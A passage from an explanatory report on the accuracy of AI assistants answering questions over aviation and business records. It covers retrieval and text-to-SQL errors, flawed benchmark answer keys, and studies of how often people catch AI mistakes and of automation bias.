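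Fitting the records into a model's context window does not guarantee a right answer. The 350 hotel pages total about 209,000 tokens, slightly more than o3 could read at once, so it received most of them. It still answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On a set of long financial reports, where a much smaller share of the collection fit, it answered 4% correctly, compared with 60% with retrieval. Models have improved since then, and a current one would probably do better on the hotel questions, but to find the maximum among 500 notices it must still read all 500 numbers without missing any.

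Another approach is to have the model read the records one at a time. The University of Michigan's *U-M Maizey In Depth* describes a "Batch App", now available in Maizey for PDF files, that asks the same questions about every document in a folder and returns the answers as a table. It doesn't select records by similarity, so it won't miss one because of its wording. Koshorek and colleagues similarly had a model turn each hotel page into a row of a database. When the researchers chose the columns themselves, queries on that database answered 90% of the hotel questions correctly.

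The errors that remain come from misreading, and they can make a count very inaccurate even when the model reads most records correctly. Suppose 10 of 500 incident reports involve a bird strike, and the model misses 10% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports. It will flag 9 real cases and about 10 false ones, and report a total of about 19. The model classified about 98% of the reports correctly, but its count is nearly double the true figure.

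A maximum is even more sensitive to misreadings, since a single one can change the result. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a digit to any delay, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 notices is about 39%. This error is easier to catch than a wrong count, because the user can open the notice reported as having the longest delay.

### Questions about incident reports

Similarity search suits incident reports better than delay notices when the user wants reports that resemble a description. *Kaona* (Paradis, Matthews and colleagues) describes a tool that NASA built for this. The tool splits the narratives in NASA's reporting system into sentences, makes embeddings and returns the most similar narratives. An analyst who needs a few good examples for a newsletter does not need every similar report.

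Reading a report correctly is harder than finding it. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with NASA's safety analysts on which human factors, such as fatigue or confusion, played a part in incidents from NASA's database. ChatGPT agreed with the analysts 61% of the time. It was given the narratives, so retrieval errors don't explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since choosing between "confusion" and "distraction" is partly a matter of judgement, and ChatGPT tended to name a factor only when the evidence was clear.

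*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test on 300 US accident narratives. The model had to list the events, hazards, human factors and other items in each narrative, state which led to which, and quote the text supporting each item. The main measure, F1, combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items it found. SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, reached at best 32% on the items and 7% on the links between them. Qwen3-8B, a larger but still small model, reached 51% and 35% on a subset of 35 narratives. Frontier models would presumably score higher, but organisations that want to keep reports on their own computers may well choose a small model.

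Nanyonga and colleagues' results on quotations are useful for anyone who plans to check answers by the quoted text. Even in the better of two setups, only 59% of SmolLM2's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. They add that a real quotation may not support the item it accompanies. For example, a narrative may contain the words "the pilot had slept four hours" even though the investigators did not name fatigue as a factor.

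High scores in this field also need careful reading. Nanyonga and colleagues cite an earlier system that read aviation accident reports, where at least 95% of the causes and 98% of the links it produced were correct. Those figures come from checking the system's output against the source text, so they don't count causes it missed. A system that listed only the most obvious cause of each accident could score very well.

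*Aviation Safety QA Dataset for Extracting Knowledge From Incident Reports* tests question answering more directly. Experts wrote its questions, which concern safety events and how people responded to them. A model extracted the answers, and people then checked them. A system could do well on these questions and still fail to count how many reports describe the same event.

The records also limit what an assistant can truthfully answer. Tikayat Ray and colleagues explain that NASA removes the day from each date and gives the time only as one of four six-hour periods, to protect the people who file reports. An assistant that gives the exact day of an incident from this database has almost certainly made it up. Analysts also merge several reports of the same incident into one record, so the number of records differs from the number of reports submitted.

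### When the answer is "none"

A safety analyst might ask whether any crew has reported a false terrain warning at a certain airport, and the assistant might reply that there are no such reports. One matching report would prove the reply wrong, and similarity search has a fair chance of finding it because its wording is probably close to the question's. This makes the task easier than finding a maximum. But the reply is still a claim about every report in the database, and the model received only a few of them.

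A "none" answer is less reliable when more of the questions have a matching report. Suppose the search finds a matching report 90% of the time when one exists, and the assistant answers "none" whenever the search finds nothing. If 50 of an analyst's 100 questions have a match, the assistant will give 50 correct "none" answers and 5 false ones, so 9% of them are wrong. If 90 have a match, it will give 10 correct "none" answers and 9 false ones, so almost half are wrong. Analysts tend to ask about things they suspect have happened, so their questions are closer to the second case.

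An assistant that answers "I found no matching report in the passages I searched" makes a narrower and safer claim than one that says no such report exists, but the analyst must still decide whether to look further. Lin's Maizey often replied "I don't know" to questions about papers it had indexed, so either reply is weak evidence that the records contain nothing relevant.

Even a complete search would find only what people recorded. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident records from many countries, cites a count of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, of which only 57% had a published final report. It also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame and worries about their careers as reasons for not reporting incidents. NASA notes in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports it receives, so a matching report does not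 prove that the event happened as described.

### Abdulhak and colleagues' three reasons

Abdulhak and colleagues argue that ChatATC should be limited to non-safety-critical roles because language models hallucinate, it is unclear how to verify their outputs, and nobody can see how a model arrived at an answer. They add that none of these problems is unique to air traffic management.

Hallucination is the most familiar of the three errors, but it may not explain the San Francisco answer. The paper does not confirm that the February 2009 notice gives a maximum delay of 784 minutes. If the notice does give that figure, ChatATC reported it correctly and was wrong only in claiming that no other delay was longer.

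The difficulty of verification is a stronger reason, and the evidence since 2024 supports it. Abdulhak and colleagues could check the 13 notices in their first experiment by reading them. But to check the San Francisco maximum, they had to search the notices by hand, which a manager planning the day's traffic would be unlikely to do.

The lack of interpretability comes partly from the system's design. Nobody can fully trace how GPT-4 chose its words, but a retrieval system can record which passages it gave the model. If ChatATC had displayed "based on 4 of 500 notices" next to its answer, the manager would have known not to trust a maximum. Maizey can name its source documents, but because hundreds of notices were combined in one text file, the manager would have learned very little from the file name.

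## Errors in answers computed by generated database queries

A database would have had little trouble with the question that ChatATC got wrong. Suppose the San Francisco notices are in a table called `notices`, with one column for the airport and another for the maximum delay. The query for the longest delay is one line:

```sql
SELECT MAX(max_delay) FROM notices WHERE airport = 'SFO';
```

The database checks every San Francisco row, however many notices there are, and returns 1,444. Text-to-SQL handles counts, averages and rankings in the same way, so the answer doesn't depend on which passages a search finds or on the model's arithmetic. The remaining risk is that the query is valid SQL but answers a different question, as the earlier one for Newark did.

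### From question to query

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that divide the work into schema linking, query generation, correction and ranking. Schema linking means matching the words of the question to tables and columns. If the manager asks for the longest delay at Newark, the system has to translate "Newark" into the code EWR in the airport column and match "delay" to either the maximum-delay or the average-delay column. The model then writes the query and the software runs it. If the database rejects the query, perhaps because the model misspelled a column name, the model receives the error message and tries again. Some systems write several queries and rank them, for instance by how many of the others return the same result.

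The correction step mostly helps with mistakes that the database can detect, such as invalid syntax or a column that doesn't exist. The database can't detect when a valid query differs from what the manager meant. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, call these errors "silent semantic divergences". They point out that a faulty query may even return the right rows from a test database, for example because the test data contains no blank entries. A builder could test an assistant on last year's notices, find nothing wrong, and get the first wrong answer when someone leaves a field empty.

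### Twelve rows, five programs

The following table lists invented Newark notices dated November 2022. Times are in UTC, aviation's worldwide reference time, which is five hours ahead of Newark on these dates.

| program | notice | issued | start_time | max_delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 8 Nov 14:00 | 8 Nov 16:00 | 90 |
| A | revision | 8 Nov 17:00 | 8 Nov 16:00 | 120 |
| A | revision | 8 Nov 20:00 | 8 Nov 16:00 | 150 |
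| A | cancellation | 8 Nov 23:00 | 8 Nov 16:00 | |
| B | first | 12 Nov 13:00 | 12 Nov 18:00 | 210 |
| B | cancellation | 12 Nov 15:00 | 12 Nov 18:00 | |
| C | first | 17 Nov 15:00 | 17 Nov 17:00 | 60 |
| C | revision | 17 Nov 19:00 | 17 Nov 17:00 | 80 |
| D | first | 23 Nov 12:00 | 23 Nov 19:00 | 100 |
| D | cancellation | 23 Nov 16:00 | 23 Nov 19:00 | |
| E | first | 30 Nov 22:00 | 1 Dec 01:00 | 70 |
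| E | revision | 1 Dec 02:00 | 1 Dec 01:00 | 75 |

The manager asks, "How many programs were there?" The simplest query counts the rows and returns 12:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM notices;
```

Counting each program once returns 5:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT program) FROM notices;
```

However, the command center cancelled programs B and D before they began, so neither of them ever held a flight. To leave them out, the query has to compare the time of each cancellation with the program's start. This one returns 3:

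```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT program) FROM notices
WHERE program NOT IN (
  SELECT program FROM notices
  WHERE notice = 'cancellation' AND issued < start_time);
```

All three queries run without an error message, and each number is right for some purpose. A supervisor who wants to know how many notices the command center sent needs 12. Someone studying how often planners thought a program was necessary needs 5, and a manager who wants to know how often programs actually held flights needs 3. The question as typed could call for either 5 or 3. A colleague would probably ask which the manager meant, and so might a system built to abstain, but most systems will just return a number.

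Even when a model interprets the question correctly, its query can return the wrong count. A simpler query that excludes every program with a cancellation notice returns 2 instead of 3, because it also excludes program A, which ran for seven hours before the command center ended it early.

Blank entries can cause worse errors. If the `program` column were left empty in the record of program D's cancellation, the query above would return 0. In SQL, comparing anything with a blank gives "unknown" instead of true or false, so the database can't establish that any program is absent from the list of cancelled ones, and it excludes them all. Mishra and colleagues give this use of `NOT IN`, where `NOT EXISTS` would be safer, as an example of the plausible wrong queries they write for their benchmark. Here `NOT EXISTS` would return 4, counting program D because nothing links the cancellation to it.

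Date filters can also produce wrong counts. Program E began at 20:00 on 30 November in Newark, which is 01:00 on 1 December in UTC. If the manager asks how many programs ran in November and the query filters on the stored UTC start times, it misses E and returns 2. Converting the times to Newark time fixes this unless the filter reads `BETWEEN '2022-11-01' AND '2022-11-30'`. When a column holds times as well as dates, the database treats the second date as midnight at the start of 30 November. The filter then drops everything that began later that day, including E, so both queries return the same wrong answer.

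The maximum is also unreliable. `MAX(max_delay)` returns 210 minutes for this table, but that value comes from program B, which never ran. The longest delay in a program that did run was 150 minutes. The average of the column is 106 minutes, close to the correct average of 102 from the final figures for the three programs that ran, so a manager would have no reason to question it.

### Specialists make the same mistakes

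OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes similar problems in the work of human analysts. It lists wrongly joined tables, misapplied filters and unhandled blanks as common failures that "can silently invalidate results". The best evidence of how often specialists make such mistakes comes from the answer keys of text-to-SQL benchmarks. For each question, a specialist writes a reference query, and a system gets the point if its own query returns the same rows.

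Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the answer keys of two widely used benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. They built a reviewing agent, SAR-Agent, on OpenAI's o3 model. Given a question and its reference query, the agent writes a small test query, runs it on the database and uses the result to decide what to test next, for up to 30 rounds. It then reports whether the reference query is correct and whether the question is clear.

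Two of the four researchers independently checked every problem the agent reported, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then searched other questions on the same databases for the same mistakes, and for BIRD they added errors from an earlier audit. They judged 263 of the 498 BIRD items (52.8%) to be wrong or ambiguous. For Spider, only 121 of the 547 reference queries were public, and the researchers found faults in 76 of those items (62.8%).

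They sorted the faults into four patterns. Some items have more than one.

| Pattern | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not match the question's wording | Includes both end values when the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or tables | Ignores that one event has several budget rows to add up | 152 | 44 |
| Query relies on wrong subject knowledge | Counts kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12" | 28 | 9 |
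| Question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Misreading the data was the most common pattern in both benchmarks, and counting notices as programs is an error of this kind. Other faults in the keys also match the Newark example. Four of the Spider queries stopped at the start of the last day, as the November filter does, and four others counted rows that a join had duplicated. In a BIRD question about the slowest lap of a race, the database held lap times as text, which it sorts character by character. If someone had loaded the San Francisco delays as text, 784 would rank above 1444, because 7 comes after 1. (So would 99.)

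People confirmed 228 of the 274 BIRD items (83%) that the audit's agent flagged as faulty, and 70 of the 79 Spider items (89%). They did not check everything the agent had passed, so the audit may have missed some faults. Not all the faults are serious. For example, seven Spider items were ambiguous because the wording didn't specify that the answer had to leave out quotation marks.

These percentages are error rates for the answer keys, not for queries written by language models. They show that specialists often get the query wrong even in good conditions. For BIRD, annotators worked on the items independently and an expert then reviewed the results, which is more care than most requests for a delay figure get.

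Faulty answer keys also make it hard to tell how good a system is. Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the BIRD benchmark's larger development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The systems moved five places on average and as many as nine. On 12 questions where only the reference query was corrected, CHESS went from being marked wrong to being marked right. In 11 of those, its original query already matched the corrected one.

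Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost points when the answer key was corrected, because it had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. On two questions, both the system and the specialist who wrote the answer had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, so the benchmark had marked the system right. An airline runs the same risk if its own analyst writes the test questions for an assistant. If the analyst and the assistant both count each notice as a separate program, the test will mark the wrong count as correct.

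### Scores on company databases

Businesses already depend on systems that answer questions by generating database queries. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that Uber's system handles over 1.2 million queries a month. Top benchmark scores are also very high. When Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) checked the leaderboards for *Argo-Bench* on 24 September 2026, the top score was 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, up from 23.8% at its release, and 82.4% on BIRD, where people score 93.0%.

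It is unclear what the 96.7% score means. If more than half of the reference queries were still wrong, a system that always wrote correct SQL could hardly score that high. Either the reference queries have improved since the audit, which used the August 2025 version, or systems have learned to reproduce their mistakes, or both. The benchmark's makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, and according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site, scores may still change slightly as the lab checks its evaluation. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* traces most of the failures it examined to problems with the benchmark itself, including changed data, datasets that were no longer available and ambiguous questions.

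Tests that imitate a company's internal databases are more useful for judging an assistant for operational data. Mishra and colleagues wrote 550 questions for six invented businesses and had a second person independently write each reference query. The smallest databases have 10 tables and the largest has 177, with abbreviated column names and several tables that represent the same customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, correctly answered 87.4% of the questions about small databases, 74.9% of those about medium ones and 68.7% of those about large ones. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy because they leave out queries that failed to run. On the larger databases, the most common failure was a query that ran but returned the wrong result.

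Ma and colleagues made their test harder by spreading the data for each question over several databases, with mismatched identifiers and facts buried in free text. They took the correct answers from the data before making these changes. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 57%, which may overstate its accuracy because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even alongside wrong statements. Of the wrong answers, 11% came from looking in the wrong place. In 31%, the plan could not have worked, for instance because the agent averaged each book's average rating instead of averaging all the ratings. In 57%, the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly. One agent searched for "MALE" in patient records and also matched "FEMALE", just as a search for "WIND" in a maintenance log would match "WINDSHIELD". These percentages are rough, because another model sorted the errors and fully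 agreed with a human reviewer on only two-thirds of a sample. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and Lee, 2026) also found that agents failed mainly in constructing the analysis.

The most recent of these tests is Tomitsuka and colleagues' own, from October 2026. They simulated a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and stored its records in 235 tables. The correct answers come from the simulator, so they don't depend on a specialist's query. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models, solving 34.8% of the 210 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%. Many of the tasks require forecasts, fraud detection or budget decisions, which are very different from looking up a delay, so the low scores are less alarming than they look. Opus averaged 90 points out of 100 on financial tasks and 35 on forecasts.

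The errors are familiar, though. One task depended on which customers were members when the company sent them an offer. A customer whose card failed lost the benefits of membership after seven days, but the contract remained active in the records for weeks. Twenty-four runs used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The same reasoning would count program B as having run. In another task, the company's app reported each courier's position every half hour, but the database kept only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got the monthly totals wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway.

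A real company's records would probably be harder to use. Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately left out obsolete tables and conflicting figures, and the consultants who advised them called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The researchers intend the scores for comparing models, not as estimates of accuracy on a real company's data.

### Writing the definitions down

If "program" can mean three things, the obvious remedy is to tell the model which meaning the organisation uses. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this remedy on 1,066 questions adapted from the logs of real business users, mostly about finance and treasury. For 96% of the questions, the right query depends on rules that appear in neither the question nor the description of the tables, such as how the company defines a measure of profit. On a sample of 212 questions, the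 researchers compared human experts with Claude Code, an agent running on Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Provided with the question and table descriptions | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6 | 33 |
| A long company document | 15 | 46 |
| Short notes with the relevant rules | 20 | 84 |

The experts could answer most of the questions once they had the relevant rule, but the agent could rarely turn the rule into a correct query. Current models would probably do better, but the gap may not have closed.

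Other results are mixed. In Tomitsuka and colleagues' budget tasks, stating what the company's courier bonuses were for, and that it had withheld some of them at random, raised the average score from 18.5 to 61.7. Ma and colleagues gave their agents hints about faults in the data, and the scores rose or fell by no more than five points. One agent had the right answer to a question but changed it to a wrong one after reading a hint about mismatched identifiers that applied only to other questions. A line in the table description such as "count a program only if it began" takes almost no effort to add and seems likely to help, but a builder would have to test whether the model applies it.

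### Aviation maintenance

The aviation evidence is older and weaker. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote both the 1,079 questions and the reference queries for Sutanto and colleagues' test on real maintenance records. It wrote each query first and then a question to fit it, which makes the pair more likely to match but may produce questions that no mechanic would ask. The same model then judged whether each query's result was enough to answer its question. Sutanto and colleagues concede that some reference answers may be poor.

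The researchers tested four open models, and DeepSeek-V3 did best. Under the strict rule, which requires the same rows and columns as the reference, the models scored between 18% and 24%. Only about 60 of DeepSeek-V3's queries failed to run, so most of its mismatches came with no error message. But many of the mismatches were probably harmless. One model correctly named the repair shop with the most tickets but got no credit because it left out the number of tickets. The models did worse on easy questions (19%) than on the hardest ones (30%), which the researchers attribute to easy questions having several acceptable answers.

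The same models scored between 69 and 82 out of 100 on the researchers' softer measure, which gives partial credit. This measure is too lenient for counting because it ignores how often a value appears. It checks only whether each value in the model's result appears anywhere in the reference result, and the reverse. If a model were asked to list the Newark programs and returned 12 entries for 5 programs, it would get full marks, but anyone who counted the entries would report 12 programs.

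## How people check answers and what they miss

The protection an advisory role gives depends on how often people catch wrong answers before acting on them and how long checking takes.

### What a check requires

A manager can check the 784-minute delay in ChatATC's San Francisco answer by opening one notice, but would have to look at every other San Francisco notice to confirm that it was the longest. Checking a count, an average or an answer of "none" also requires the whole collection.

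If it takes 20 seconds to open a notice and find the delay, confirming the maximum delay would take nearly three hours for the 500 notices in the San Francisco instance. For all 86,842 notices in the archive, it would take about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks.

The time an assistant saves is

time to do the work by hand − time to ask − time to check

Suppose a manager would need ten minutes to find one program's delay by hand. Asking the assistant takes a minute and checking its answer takes 20 seconds, so the manager saves more than eight minutes. If the question is which delay was the longest, checking the answer requires the same reading as finding it by hand, so using the assistant adds a minute. Skipping the check would save the three hours of reading, which must be tempting on a busy day.

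Disproving a claim that no delay exceeded 784 minutes can take much less work than confirming it, because one notice with a longer delay is enough. If 45 of the 500 notices have longer delays, a manager who opens 20 at random has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one notice does, the chance is 4%. A quick sample is therefore worth taking, but it mostly catches answers that are badly wrong.

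When the delays are already in a database, the manager can check the answer by reading the query instead of the rows. This takes a minute or two, but the manager has to know enough SQL to see what the query leaves out, and even specialists often get such queries wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. If the same holds for operational data, users will accept counts and maximums with less checking than single facts, even though counts and maximums are more likely to be wrong.

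### Business users reading an explanation

An assistant can describe in plain words what it did, so that users who can't read code have something to check. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well this works. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development who used marketing data at least monthly but had no professional programming or data science experience. Each read a language model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company. The answers explained the method and the result but left out the code. The researchers had corrected the explanations where necessary to match the code.

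The participants had good reason to be suspicious. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its method in their own words before judging it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 base pay.

Even so, they detected none of the flaws consistently. Only one of the ten participants noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. One question was why sales peaked on certain dates, and the answer left out holidays. Most participants missed this, though noticing it takes no technical knowledge and people in marketing think about holidays all the time. In general, they were better at spotting something wrong in an answer than something missing from it. That is discouraging for operational data, where a missing record can change a total.

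Virk and Liu then tried to make the answers easier to check. They showed 18 new participants a version with clearly separated steps, and another that also listed two alternatives to each step. The separated steps helped most with one simple flaw. The model was supposed to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the first survey, compared with eight of nine who saw the separated steps. Only four of nine noticed it when the alternatives were also listed, perhaps because there was more technical text to read. These groups are so small that, even if the layout made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between five of ten and eight of nine about one time in seven.

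The model was Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The questions, many of them about forecasting and optimisation, were also harder than a request for a delay figure. A traffic manager would know the records better than the participants knew an imaginary company's sales. However, a more accurate model doesn't improve readers' ability to notice the errors that remain.

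### Analysts who can see the data

People with more experience and better tools catch more errors. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 employees of a large software company check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. All had experience of data analysis, though many were managers or engineers by title. They could read the tool's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data and the intermediate tables. They had about 40 minutes and could work at their own pace. A practice task with a deliberate error had alerted them to possible mistakes.

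In 41 of 52 checks, people started with the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done, often glancing at the data for support. They tended to examine the data closely only after something seemed wrong. This is efficient, but if a faulty analysis comes with a sensible-sounding explanation, they may never see a reason to look further.

One task contained the same mistake as counting notices as programs. The task was to count incoming flights to a city, but the AI counted rows in a table of bookings, where one flight can have many rows. One analyst thought 2,800 flights was too many for a day and looked for the cause. Another was sceptical at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

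In another task, the AI counted the units customers had returned instead of the number of different products. An analyst looked through the original data and read the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should be. Because the analyst's expected answer came partly from that explanation, it included the same mistake, so it matched the AI's result and the analyst accepted it.

Gu and colleagues do not report how many errors the analysts caught, but their appendix lists the steps of every check in order. It records the analyst noticing a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of a faulty analysis, but not in the other 11. This suggests that the analysts missed at least a quarter of the errors, although a few may have recognised one only when giving their verdict. They also spent time on false alarms, noticing a possible problem in 6 of the 13 checks of a correct analysis.

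### Scientists checking their own data

The marketing staff and the analysts were checking answers about unfamiliar data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten researchers who study how cells are arranged in tissue as they worked on their own images for about an hour with Claude Science, an Anthropic tool that runs analyses on request. Most sessions used Claude Opus 5 and the rest Opus 4.8, so this is by far the most recent of the three user studies.

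The researchers recorded 104 brief glances at results, 75 close inspections and 22 cases of returning to the same result. All ten biologists said they wouldn't trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code. But seeing a result could be slow. One biologist asked for a script to open the results in a familiar image viewer, but the script failed, and it took another 24 minutes to get a working view. Hugie and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying a coding assistant's suggestions.

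Knowing the data helped in ways that no explanation could. One biologist knew the tool's warnings about one part of the image were right because she remembered that an antibody had run out during the experiment. But experts can also miss an error because they find a plausible reason for it. Another biologist attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, when the tool had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cells' boundaries. A traffic manager who sees a strange delay figure might likewise attribute it to a bad storm that month and not check it.

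The biologists who inspected results more closely also expected less help from such tools. With ten people, it is impossible to tell whether their doubt caused the closer inspection or resulted from it. Hugie and colleagues did not audit the final results, so their study describes how experts check but not what share of errors they miss.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

In all of these studies, people knew that they were supposed to be checking. In ordinary work they have other things to do, and automation bias becomes a larger concern. Much of the early research on it took place in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in a 1998 study of pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays, divided the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction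 from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. (An omission error is the person's mistake, although a record missing from an assistant's answer could easily cause one.)

The most detailed figures come from an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and respond when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

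On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Misplaced confidence in the aid doesn't fully explain this, because they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, and it was right 94% of the time.

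The aid also helped students respond correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. An imperfect assistant can raise average performance while making people much worse at the moments when it fails. Whether it is worth using depends on the consequences of the errors people make then.

Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The experimenters did not create that feeling, so it may be that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Pilots were also prone to "remember" seeing confirming information that had not been there, so a person's report of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

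A second person may help less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found the crews just as likely to miss events the automation didn't report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This seems plausible, since people can learn to question an instruction on the screen, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the automation didn't report.

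### Professionals given wrong advice

The best recent experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

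Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

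Both groups had access to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment that suggests it is. Incorrect AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below what they achieved without help.

A study of radiologists found a larger effect, though it did not involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so a wrong suggestion still left more than half of their ratings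 wrong, although they could see the whole image.

Part of this may be an effect of advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-written. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. A traffic manager might also accept a wrong figure from a colleague, though colleagues don't usually answer hundreds of questions a day.

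### Evidence that experts catch errors

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some studies find little of it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts this way and found much weaker bias than the rest. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

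This is a fair objection to much of the research, but not all of it. Virk and Liu paid for good checking and still found little of it. The physicians in Pakistan were diagnosing cases, which is their job, although the patients were fictional.

Incorrect AI advice also misled people at low rates in some large or specialised samples. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more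 frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice overturned correct judgements, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The percentages for the public and the cadets appear to have the same problem. The pathologists also corrected 29 wrong judgements because of the AI, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good.

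Still, the people in the favourable studies, like the analysts who noticed problems in 28 of 39 faulty analyses, had relevant expertise, a reason to check and the evidence in view. The pathologists had also made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. A traffic manager with the right notice open is in a similar position and would probably catch most misreported delays. When the answer is a maximum or a count, the manager has the expertise and a reason to check, but sees only a small part of the evidence.

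### How many errors get through

The number of wrong answers that reach a decision is

number of answers × share that are wrong × share of errors that the checker misses

If 2% of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker who catches 60% of the 20 errors stops 12 and misses 8. The 60% is a plausible assumption because it falls between two observed rates. The analysts noticed a possible problem in 72% of faulty analyses, and the students with the automated aid ignored only about 35% of its wrong instructions. The table shows how many errors get through per 1,000 answers for other values.

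| Share of answers that are wrong | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 60% | Checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 2% | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

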